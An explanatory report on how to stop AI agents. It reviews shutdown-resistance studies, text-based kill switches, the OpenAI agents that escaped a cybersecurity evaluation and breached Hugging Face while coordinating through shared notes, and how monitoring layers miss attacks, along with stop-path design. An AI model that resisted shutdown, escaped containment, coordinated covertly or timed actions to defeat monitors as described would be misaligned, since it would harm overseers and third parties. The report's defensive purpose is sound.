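Researchers disagree about why models do this. Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in crisis scenarios, and many people took the results as evidence that models act to preserve themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the scenarios made a harmful action the only way for the model to keep its goal. Some models also justified what they did by their value to the organisation. The review concludes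 that such evidence cannot yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the scenario's design triggers.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a similar point about a test in which a small model must choose between "KEEP" and "STOP". Choosing "KEEP" avoids shutdown within the test but does not show that the model has a motive or intention to stay on.

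Another reading is that models have learned to finish what they start. Some of the explanations in *ShutdownMod* fit this. In one test, the request told Kimi that it had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process) and must stop. Kimi replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In another test, it verified a request but postponed stopping because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Models explicitly put the task first in 12% of the failures on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 25.8% on SWE-chat.

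Non-compliance was also lowest in all three collections when the message said that the task had been cancelled. An agent trying to finish its task would behave this way, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. This evidence is limited because the cancellation message differed from the others in other ways too, and it did not order the agent to terminate. The stated reasons are also uncertain evidence, because a separate model classified them and the reasons a model gives for its conduct may not be what caused it.

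The remaining possibility is that the model wrongly resolves a conflict between its instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised this question in a July 2025 post, "Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?" (cited in *Instrumental Choices*, 2026). Suppose the company tells the database agent to finish a migration and also to allow shutdown. If the shutdown comes halfway through, the agent can't obey both instructions and hasn't been told which takes priority. Clear wording made a difference in Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish's tests, which supports this explanation. The 97% rate under an explicit instruction counts against it, although even an explicit instruction may not state that it takes priority over the task.

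Better experiments could separate these explanations. If the model is confused, telling it that shutdown overrides the task should end the resistance. If it is trying to finish its work, it should stop resisting once no work is left. If it is trying to preserve itself, it should resist even when it has no task. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the prompt, so their results do not show how the model would act on a goal acquired in training.

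The reason a system resists shutdown matters when choosing how to correct it through training, since clearer instructions might fix confusion but not a wish to survive. The reason matters much less if the system cannot reach its off switch.

### What contrived tests can establish

A contrived test can show that a behaviour is possible. The tampering tests, for example, show that current training does not always produce models that leave an off switch alone. Tests can also compare models or instructions, as long as everything else stays the same. They are much weaker evidence of how often a behaviour will happen in ordinary use, because researchers choose how often to put the agent in a situation that encourages it.

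Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tried to measure misconduct in more ordinary situations. They used language models to generate 1,396 workplace scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful. Each scenario contains facts that might tempt an agent to misbehave and at least one acceptable way to deal with the problem. They tested 21 models in these scenarios, and another model judged whether each agent had taken the scenario's harmful action, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data.

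In scenarios about resisting shutdown or restrictions, agents took the harmful action 15.8% of the time, compared with an average of 20.9% across all scenarios and 26.0% in scenarios that tempted an agent to save effort. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models especially carefully on shutdown.

The 15.8% covers harmful actions of any of the chosen kinds in scenarios where the pressure was shutdown or restriction. It is not the share of agents that tampered with an off switch, so it can't be treated as a lower estimate of the behaviour measured by the 97%. Every scenario also contained a temptation, so the 15.8% is not a rate for everyday work.

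A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that its surroundings were real in some runs and simulated in others. It took the harmful action in 21.25% of the supposedly real cases and 18.75% of the simulated ones. The difference is only ten cases across 400 scenarios, but it suggests that tests may slightly understate the problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks with the stop request included, and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The same models gave genuine deployment transcripts an average of 0.81, so they rated the SWE-chat tests about as realistic as actual use.

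Results showing zero failures also need careful interpretation. Four of the seven models complied with every request in 3,000 SWE-chat tests each, but those tests came from only 50 recorded sessions, and responses within a session are likely to be similar. If each session counts as one observation, a model that fails at least once in about 6% of such sessions could still show zero failures in 50. The tests also began after the request had arrived, so they could not detect an agent persuading its operator never to send one.

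### Kill switches made of text

A website owner may want to halt an agent that belongs to someone else. The owner can't revoke the agent's credentials for other services or close its host program, but does control what the agent reads on the site. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) call a signal placed in that content an external kill switch, and introduce a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test it.

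"External" here means only that the signal comes from outside the agent, which is narrower than its meaning for a structural safeguard. The signal is text, so nothing halts unless the model reads it and stops.

KILLBENCH sets web-browsing agents to work on harmful tasks such as collecting personal data or harassing people. It has eight kinds of task and 550 prompts, which use known techniques for getting past a model's training. Lee and colleagues put one of four stop texts on the second page that the agent visits:

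- a handwritten command to halt
- a notice citing computer-crime laws
- a string of characters optimised by computer to trigger a refusal
- AutoGuard, a text that an automated search selected for leading models to conclude that their task is illegitimate.

The main measure leaves out agents that refuse before they see the text. If 20 of 100 agents refuse before seeing the text and 40 halt as soon as they read it, the halt rate is 40 of 80, or 50%. On average, AutoGuard halted 47.1% of the remaining agents, the handwritten command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. AutoGuard's best result was 98.1%, with a version of Grok-4.3 that could also see images of the page.

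These averages hide large differences between models. Across all four texts, the halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 but only 8.9% for Gemma4. The person running the agent can also make it harder to stop. When the system prompt told Grok-4.3 to disregard halt signals on web pages, the share of all its runs that AutoGuard stopped fell from 71.3% to 31.1%. The legal notice halted only 0.16% of the agents running on a model whose safety training had been removed.

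The texts also stopped agents doing legitimate work. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 harmless tasks with no stop text on the page, 22.0% with AutoGuard, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the texts only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk exports.

The results would probably be worse in real use, where some agents would never open the page or would drop the text before the model read it. In the tests, Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent still running saw the text. Each combination in the benchmark was also run only once, so small differences, such as the gap between AutoGuard and the handwritten command, mean little.

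A text kill switch is behavioural under the distinction used for other safeguards, even though an outsider operates it. Better security may weaken it further, because developers train agents to ignore instructions that strangers leave on web pages, including stop texts. A signature could show the agent that the text is genuine, but *ShutdownMod* found that an agent may verify an order and then continue its task.

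### Stopping the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents earlier.

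| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious network activity. Responders trace it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 5 July | After a shared internal service fails, responders find that agents have compromised it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
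| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | New alerts lead OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved. It stops the active ExploitGym runs. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reports all workloads from the model family shut down, then finds and shuts down one more version. |

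On 27 June, responders knew which evaluation was producing the activity, and staff were available to advise on whether to stop it. The failure was in interpreting the alert. Stopping the run that day would not have fixed the weakness that agents used in July, but it would have given investigators time to study the activity while the agents were inactive. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

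The stop on 5 July was partial. It cut off one service and the credentials for it, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about before resuming. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI therefore restarted with an incomplete account of what had gone wrong, and within a day agents had found another way out.

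Perez notes that Hugging Face's security staff and their AI agents stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. This supports putting controls at the target, since a company can block access to its own systems without identifying the attacker or getting the attacker's cooperation. But Hugging Face could not shut down agents running on OpenAI's computers. Only OpenAI could do that, and it did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and 23 days after the first alert.

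Even then, the shutdown took more than a week. OpenAI stopped the active evaluations on 20 July and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but found another version of the model family still running on 29 July. It has since begun building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. It also now expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert about it within 30 minutes.

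The incident suggests that a working off switch does little good if nobody realises it is time to use it. The long delay came mostly from people who did not recognise what they were seeing, and OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to their attempts to solve the evaluation, so the incident is poor evidence about shutdown resistance.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez looked for the same problem in a much larger set of cases, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He set aside 80 incidents for developing his method, which left 1,400 to classify. He excluded those in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

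For each incident, Perez asked what had stopped the system: an automatic technical cutoff, a decision by a private firm, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing. He also asked whether a stop would have been feasible and, if so, whether the missing element was technical, as opposed to legal or institutional. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the incidents on these questions. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set, and judged the hard cases himself.

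He found no stop mechanism in roughly 80% of the incidents, about 970 cases. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. For example, a website may be technically easy to take offline, but nobody may have the authority to order it. For physical harms and for agents, the missing element was mostly technical.

The 80% is not the chance that an attempt to stop an AI system will fail, because in many incidents nobody may have tried. The database also includes only publicly reported harms, so it leaves out systems that someone stopped before they did damage. A report written soon after an event may not mention a later stop. These gaps probably make stopping look rarer than it is, though unreported harms that nobody stopped would have the opposite effect.

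The coding adds further uncertainty. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents. Because "no stop" is such a common answer, they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for this question, which implies chance agreement of about 63%. The models achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, as it does here, so the finding that most incidents had no stop is more secure than it would seem from kappa alone.

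The finding about what was missing is less certain. The models agreed in only 60% of cases (kappa 0.32) on whether a stop would have been feasible. Answering that question requires imagining a safeguard that did not exist, often from a short news report. Even when the models agreed, both could be wrong, since two models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake.

The evidence about agents is even more limited. Few incidents in the database involved them, and Perez's definition includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as agents built on language models. His finding that agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping is therefore a reason to check whether a given system has one, but it does not show how often agents like the database agent lack one.

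## How to build a stop the system cannot disable

To check whether a system has a working stop, engineers can trace the stop path and ask what the system could change at each step. The path has five steps. Something detects a problem, a person or a rule decides to halt the system, a signal carries the order, a component cuts the system off, and a separate check confirms that it has stopped. For the database agent, the steps might look like this.

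| Step | In the example | What the agent must not be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor reads the record of the agent's requests and raises an alert | The record, the monitor's code and its thresholds |
| Decide | The head of operations, or a fixed rule, orders a halt | The rule, the on-call list and the accounts of the people who decide |
| Signal | The order travels to the executor and the cloud provider | The network route and the key that proves who sent the order |
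| Cut | The executor refuses the agent's requests and the provider revokes its keys | The executor's code and settings, and the power to issue new keys |
| Confirm | Staff check the databases' own logs for further requests | Those logs and the list of running agents |

Detection depends on records the agent cannot edit. The host program should therefore write each request to storage that accepts new entries but no changes, using a key the agent does not have.

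The decision to stop the system needs protection even when a person makes it. An agent with access to the company's ticket system could close the ticket about its own behaviour while tidying up, even if it wasn't trying to avoid being stopped. People may also fail to act. Perez describes a man caught at the bottom of a station escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used, and he later died. A stop path therefore needs a default for when nobody decides.

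The stop signal should travel by a route that the agent's own traffic cannot block. If stop orders wait in the same queue as the agent's requests, a busy agent delays its own halt. The component that receives the orders also has to verify who sent each one. Otherwise the agent could send an order to resume.

The stop should happen in a component that the agent does not run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes such a system, which the company announced on 9 November 2026 for stopping models across its research computers. Each research job receives an identification number and sends it with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI put the stop there because research code is decentralised and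 changes often, while the inference engines have a smaller number of uniform code paths.

The stop also has to keep the agent from restarting or regaining access. Cloud software commonly restarts crashed programs, so ending the program that runs an agent may halt it for only a few seconds. An agent that can issue itself a new key can keep operating after the old one is revoked.

Confirmation that the shutdown worked should come from the systems the agent acts on, because a record of the order shows only that someone sent it. In the example, the databases' logs would show any request that arrived after the cut. The company also needs a source other than the agents to list every running copy. Control Room can block only jobs that request its permission, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly checks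 for models running outside it.

### Principles from industrial safety

Engineers in chemical plants and factories have long worked on stopping machinery whose ordinary controls have failed. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, separates the controller that runs the process from the layer that shuts it down. Suppose a controller keeps a tank three-quarters full by reading a level sensor. A separate safety system with its own sensor, logic and valve closes the inlet if the level gets too high. If both systems used the same sensor and it stuck at "half full", the controller would keep filling the tank and the safety system would not close the inlet.

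The database agent's company would make the same mistake if its monitor relied on the agent's own summary of its work, or if the monitor ran on the agent's server, where one full disk could stop both.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. But the stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as a brake that holds a raised load. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the stop by hand, and the reset must not restart it. For the database agent, this means no maintenance mode or urgent task can postpone a halt, and lifting the halt should leave the agent idle until an authorised person starts it again.

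A fail-safe default protects against faults in the stop path itself. On a train with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. An executor can work the same way if it refuses every request unless it holds a current permission. Control Room uses this design, so the engines refuse all requests whenever the service is down. According to The Insider, this mode already covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. The drawback is that a fault in one service, or an attack on it, can halt everything that depends on it.

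### Triton: an attack on the safety layer

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton, targeted Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. These controllers are separate from the plant's ordinary controls and shut the process down when, for example, pressure passes a limit. FireEye, a security firm that investigated, reported that the attackers had gained access to an engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program the controllers, and tried to reprogram them.

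The attempt failed when a check found that the program code on the controllers' redundant processors did not match. The controllers shut the process down, and the unexplained shutdown led to an investigation. A successful change could have stayed hidden until the plant needed the safety system and the system failed to act.

The safety layer had separate hardware and a single purpose, but people could still change its software over a network. A physical key switch on the controllers could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The tools for changing the safety layer therefore have to be independent too. If the database company's stop service runs on separate machines but takes updates from a code store that the agent can edit, the agent can change the stop without attacking those machines.

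The same concern applies to AI systems that help build their own safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If a model writes the code for its own stop, the stop is not independent of that model, even if the stop runs elsewhere.

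### How much a second channel adds

An obvious way to make a stop more reliable is to give it two channels. In the example, one channel could signal the executor to refuse requests, and the other could have the cloud provider revoke the agent's keys. Safety engineers have a standard way of estimating how much a second channel helps.

Suppose one channel suffers 0.02 dangerous failures a year, or one every fifty years on average. A dangerous failure here is a fault that would prevent a halt and that nobody notices until the next test or emergency. If the company tests the channel once a year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average. The chance that the channel fails when someone needs it is then

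failure rate × time between tests / 2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or 1%.

With two completely independent channels, both have to be down at once. The average chance of this over the year is

(0.02 × 1)² / 3 ≈ 0.00013, or 0.013%.

The divisor is 3 because hidden faults become more likely as the year goes on, so the two channels are most likely to be down together shortly before the test.

Real channels share some causes of failure. The executor and the cloud provider's control panel might both depend on the company's login system, and an outage there would disable both. Engineers represent this with a common-cause share, the fraction of failures that affect both channels at once. If the share is 10%, the sum becomes

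(0.9 × 0.02)² / 3 + 0.1 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.000108 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%.

The pair fails about a ninth as often as one channel, but about eight times as often as two independent channels would. Common causes account for 90% of the remaining risk. A third channel exposed to the same causes would only lower that risk to about 0.10%, so the company would do better to give one channel its own login system.

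### A system that plans against both channels

The 10% share is an estimate for accidental faults, such as corrosion or a bad batch of parts. The calculation does not apply if an agent that can plan chooses when to act and what to attack.

An agent can defeat a two-channel stop through timing alone. Suppose each channel is down 1% of the time and the faults are unrelated. Both are then down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. An emergency at a random moment has a one in 10,000 chance of falling in that period, but an agent that can read the status of both channels could wait until both are down.

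Both channels can also fail together because the same skill may get an agent past each of them. Suppose one model in a hundred could get past the first channel and one in a hundred could get past the second. If these abilities were unrelated, one in 10,000 could get past both. But if both channels are ordinary software that a model gets past by finding flaws, the models that get past one are likely to get past the other, and the figure could be close to one in a hundred.

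OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents that broke into Hugging Face combined several previously unknown flaws and shared what they found, so that one agent could continue where another had stopped. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that security controls must be robust and independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. It has since added controls that prevent research jobs from changing their own network boundaries.

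Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels after agents got past network restrictions again in September, and that either block should be enough to prevent the access that occurred. Two blocks are better than one because a mistake in one is no longer enough to let an agent through. But multiplying their failure rates does not give a valid estimate of how often an agent that studies both will get through.

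Engineers can instead trace which components an agent would have to change to defeat each shutdown channel, and remove its access to them. It also helps if the channels work in different ways. For example, the head of operations might telephone the cloud provider and have it suspend the agent's account, using a procedure that does not depend on the company's computers. An agent could still try to deceive the people on the call, but finding a software flaw would not be enough to prevent the suspension.

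### Leases and heartbeats

A stop that depends on delivering a message fails if the message gets lost. A lease avoids this by making permission expire. The executor accepts the agent's requests only until a set time, and an outside service extends that time while everything is in order. To halt the agent, the service stops renewing the lease.

A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows its sender is still working. If the monitor sends heartbeats to the executor, and the executor halts the agent when they stop, then disabling the monitor also halts the agent. Heartbeats from the agent are less useful here because a host program can keep sending them while the agent deletes backups.

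The component that enforces a lease needs a clock that the agent cannot set. The agent must also be unable to renew its own lease, even indirectly. If the renewal service extends a lease whenever the agent reports good health, the agent can renew its lease by sending that report.

The length of the lease determines how much an agent can still do after a stop signal gets lost. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute can take up to 300 more on a 15-minute lease. Operators usually renew leases early so that one missed renewal does no harm. If the service renews every five minutes, the lease always has between 10 and 15 minutes left, enough for 200 to 300 actions.

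A one-minute lease reduces the maximum to 20 actions, but it stops healthy agents more often. If the renewal service went down for ten minutes once a month, agents with one-minute leases would all halt each time, some of them halfway through moving a database. Agents with 15-minute leases, renewed every five minutes, would keep working. The company could give each key its own lease: hours for the read-only key, a few minutes for the maintenance key, and a single approved use for the deletion key.

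Control Room has something close to a very short lease. Research jobs make so many requests that the engines store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request with the central service. OpenAI says the model's output therefore ends at most 35 seconds after a stop order, and it hopes to reduce this delay to zero. At its pace, the database agent could take about 12 more actions in 35 seconds. Others have proposed building leases into hardware, with chips that run only while they have a valid licence.

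### What should trigger a halt

The simplest trigger is a threshold, such as more than ten deletions in an hour. Where to set it depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Halting is worthwhile when

chance of real harm × cost of that harm > chance of a false alarm × cost of a needless halt.

Suppose losing a database would cost the company $500,000 and a needless halt would cost $500. If a halt would come in time to save the database, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing it exceeds about 0.1%. A company that waits until it is fairly sure something is wrong will therefore wait too long.

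This leads to many false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, one of which is harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The monitor raises about 100 false alarms a day and an average of 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. On the figures above, halting every flagged run costs about $50,000 a day and prevents an average of $450,000 in losses. But people who investigate a hundred false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them. An automatic pause that is easy to lift may work better than relying on a tired reviewer to notice the real case.

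OpenAI divides the work between several layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers called activation probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage so that it misses less. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, to estimate what they miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, about 60 would probably have passed the probes in total, plus any that the reviewer could not recognise.

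OpenAI sends reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, and internal use of its coding agent, straight to the reviewer without using the probes first. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. Because a single turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. An agent working at the database agent's pace could take 600 actions in that time.

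Layers help less if they miss the same things. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 20 never, and the other 12 some of the time. The average detection rate was therefore at least 23%. If every check had an independent 23% chance of catching an attack, about three of the 40 would have escaped all ten checks. Since 20 did, some attacks were consistently invisible to this monitoring. Running it again would not reveal them, but a different kind of detector might.

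Slow change can also stay below a threshold. Suppose the company halts any agent that deletes more than 10% of its backups in one step. An agent that deletes 2% of the remaining backups in each of 50 steps never reaches the limit, but leaves only 36% of the original backups. The monitor should compare the current state with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous step. It can also keep a running total of small departures from normal and raise an alarm when the total gets too high.

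Some kinds of drift have no obvious number to track. From May onwards, agents in OpenAI's research systems left notes for one another. Late that month, an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access. A monitor that reads one run at a time could easily miss such a pattern, since much of the danger came from what many runs were doing together.

Triggers can also measure the wrong thing. According to Mediafax, OpenAI reviewed earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services and found that its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some. In some cases, an agent's failure to find the information it wanted counted as evidence that its attempt to get out had failed. A trigger for a security boundary should depend on whether the agent crossed the boundary, because an agent that gains nothing the first time may try again.

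### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

For the most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, OpenAI's rule is that responders pause the activity unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes. These alerts now page staff at any hour. Under the rule, uncertainty like that over the June alert is a reason to pause.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires the monitoring behind this rule in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires the monitoring for every use of tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

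OpenAI allows itself up to 30 minutes to send the notification after a concern surfaces, and up to another 30 minutes can pass before a pause. An agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 1,200 in that hour. The rule also relies on people to answer the page and comply. OpenAI said in August that it was building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short period, and that its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It told two members of Congress much the same, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*.

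On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements began, a model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

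Detection took only a small part of that time. An automatic stop can make people slower to act if they assume it has worked, or if they think the problem is minor because the stop has not triggered. The confirmation step is meant to prevent this. If a halt is not confirmed within a minute or two of an automatic stop, responders should receive a second alert with that information and an instruction to stop the run by hand.

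OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the incident. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI's safety case, the written argument for why the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, The Insider reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training without live internet access as the responsible approach for its most advanced models.

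A monitoring system can send Control Room a stop order without waiting for a person, which brings OpenAI closer to autonomous shutdown and addresses the failure to stop automatically in September. But the 35-second limit starts only when the order arrives, so it does not shorten the time needed to detect a problem or decide what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many false alerts have led to a halt. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how well the system works or how much of the decision to stop OpenAI has handed to software.

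### Testing the stop

Frequent testing shortens the time faults stay hidden. In the earlier calculation, one channel tested once a year fails 1% of the time, and a pair tested yearly fails 0.11% of the time. One channel tested monthly fails 0.083% of the time, which makes it more reliable than the pair tested yearly. Testing both channels monthly reduces the figure to about 0.008%, because a test also finds common-cause faults.

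These figures assume that each test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test of a single channel finds only 80% of them, because staff check that the stop order arrives but not that the provider revokes the keys. The other 20% accumulate for as long as the system is in use. Over ten years, the average chance of failure is

0.8 × 0.02 × 1 / 2 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.028, or 2.8%,

nearly three times the original estimate.

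A test should therefore cover the whole path. The company could run a copy of the database agent on dummy data, have it make a forbidden request without warning the on-call staff, and time each step until the halt appears in the dummy databases' logs. Other tests should break part of the path, for example by disconnecting the renewal service or leaving a page unanswered, to see whether the default works. Afterwards someone has to check that every protective setting is back in place, because a control left open after maintenance gives no protection, as happened with the key switch on the Triconex controllers.

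Even many successful tests give limited assurance. A tester needs about 300 successful halts in a row to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, and this assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring in place, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay shows that OpenAI can now detect a known pattern, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones because the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

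Testers have to try to defeat the stop to learn whether it withstands deliberate interference. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape their enclosures, reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. A stop that survives one such attack may still fail against a more capable attacker, so the company has to repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a more capable model or a new tool.

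## Where a running system can be halted, and what a halt leaves behind

Every method of stopping an agent interrupts it at a particular place, and what keeps running afterwards depends on that place. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent. The table applies his list to the database agent, assuming that the company rents its server from a cloud operator and uses a model hosted by an outside provider. Perez gives no speeds, so the speeds in the table are rough estimates.

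| Site | What a halt there stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | New requests from this agent | Requests it has already issued | Model provider | Seconds |
| Tool interfaces | The agent's access to a service | Other routes to the same service | The company | At the next request |
| Host program's server | The program that runs the agent | Copies started on other servers | The company or cloud operator | Seconds to minutes |
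| Model's servers | Every agent using the model there | Host programs and calls already issued | Model provider | Minutes to hours |
| Processors | All work on the affected chips | Work on other chips | Chip maker or regulator | Days, under current proposals |
| Power supply | All equipment on the circuit | Everything elsewhere | Data centre or utility | At once, unless backup power takes over |

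Once OpenAI's Control Room has cut off an agent's model output, the agent can't plan any further steps, but its last command may still be running. If that command started an hour-long database copy, the copying will continue.

A halt at the tool interfaces is the narrowest. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's credentials. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The company claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Perez warns that after losing one tool, a host program may retry, substitute another tool or take a different route. Removing the "resize database" tool from the agent's list does little if the agent still has a command shell and the maintenance key. Having the database reject the key is safer.

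Shutting down the host program's server ends the agent's cycle of requests and replies. It can also erase the program's memory, including the list of unanswered requests, which staff will need for the repair.

Halting the model's servers affects many customers who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. Such a withdrawal interrupts every agent that depends on the model, whatever the agent is doing. The interruption may be brief, since some host programs switch to another provider's model when the first stops responding.

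A large AI system runs on many computers in several places, so cutting the power at one point will not halt all of it. Perez adds that a power cut can corrupt the logs that investigators need and does not undo messages and payments already sent. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, argues for keeping power switches physical instead of putting them entirely under digital control, because software cannot operate a switch that has no digital connection. This is a good reason to have a physical switch as a last resort, but it must also cut off batteries and generators, and someone must be willing to use it. Tao acknowledges that complete control is very hard to enforce because of the number of people using AI, their differing motives and AI's growing persuasiveness.

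### Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, copies and shared channels

Work that an agent starts can continue after the agent is halted. The database agent might start sub-agents to copy several databases at once, and each sub-agent would have its own host program and keys. Halting the parent agent leaves the sub-agents running unless the company has tied their permissions to the parent's, so that revoking the parent's key also revokes theirs.

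A scheduled job is harder to notice. If the agent tells a database to delete certain files at 2 a.m., the database's own scheduler will delete them without further use of the model, the host program or the agent's keys. Of the six cuts, only a cut to the computers that run the database would prevent the deletion. The company could instead have the executor hold all scheduled jobs and recheck the agent's permission when each is due, so that halting the agent also halts its jobs.

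Copies need a separate search, as OpenAI found in July. Agents may also share a channel. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents communicated through a repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez treats this channel as another place to interrupt a system, one not among his original six. Closing it does not halt any agent, but it prevents agents from coordinating or handing over work. Staff should also clear it before a restart, because a message left there before the halt could redirect an agent that starts afterwards.

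### Controls built into the processors

Halting an agent's processors would stop it whatever software it used and whoever hosted it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that an off signal would not be enough, because nobody can reliably send one to chips that are in an unknown location, offline and physically shielded. The main proposals therefore work like a lease, letting a chip run only while it holds a current permission.

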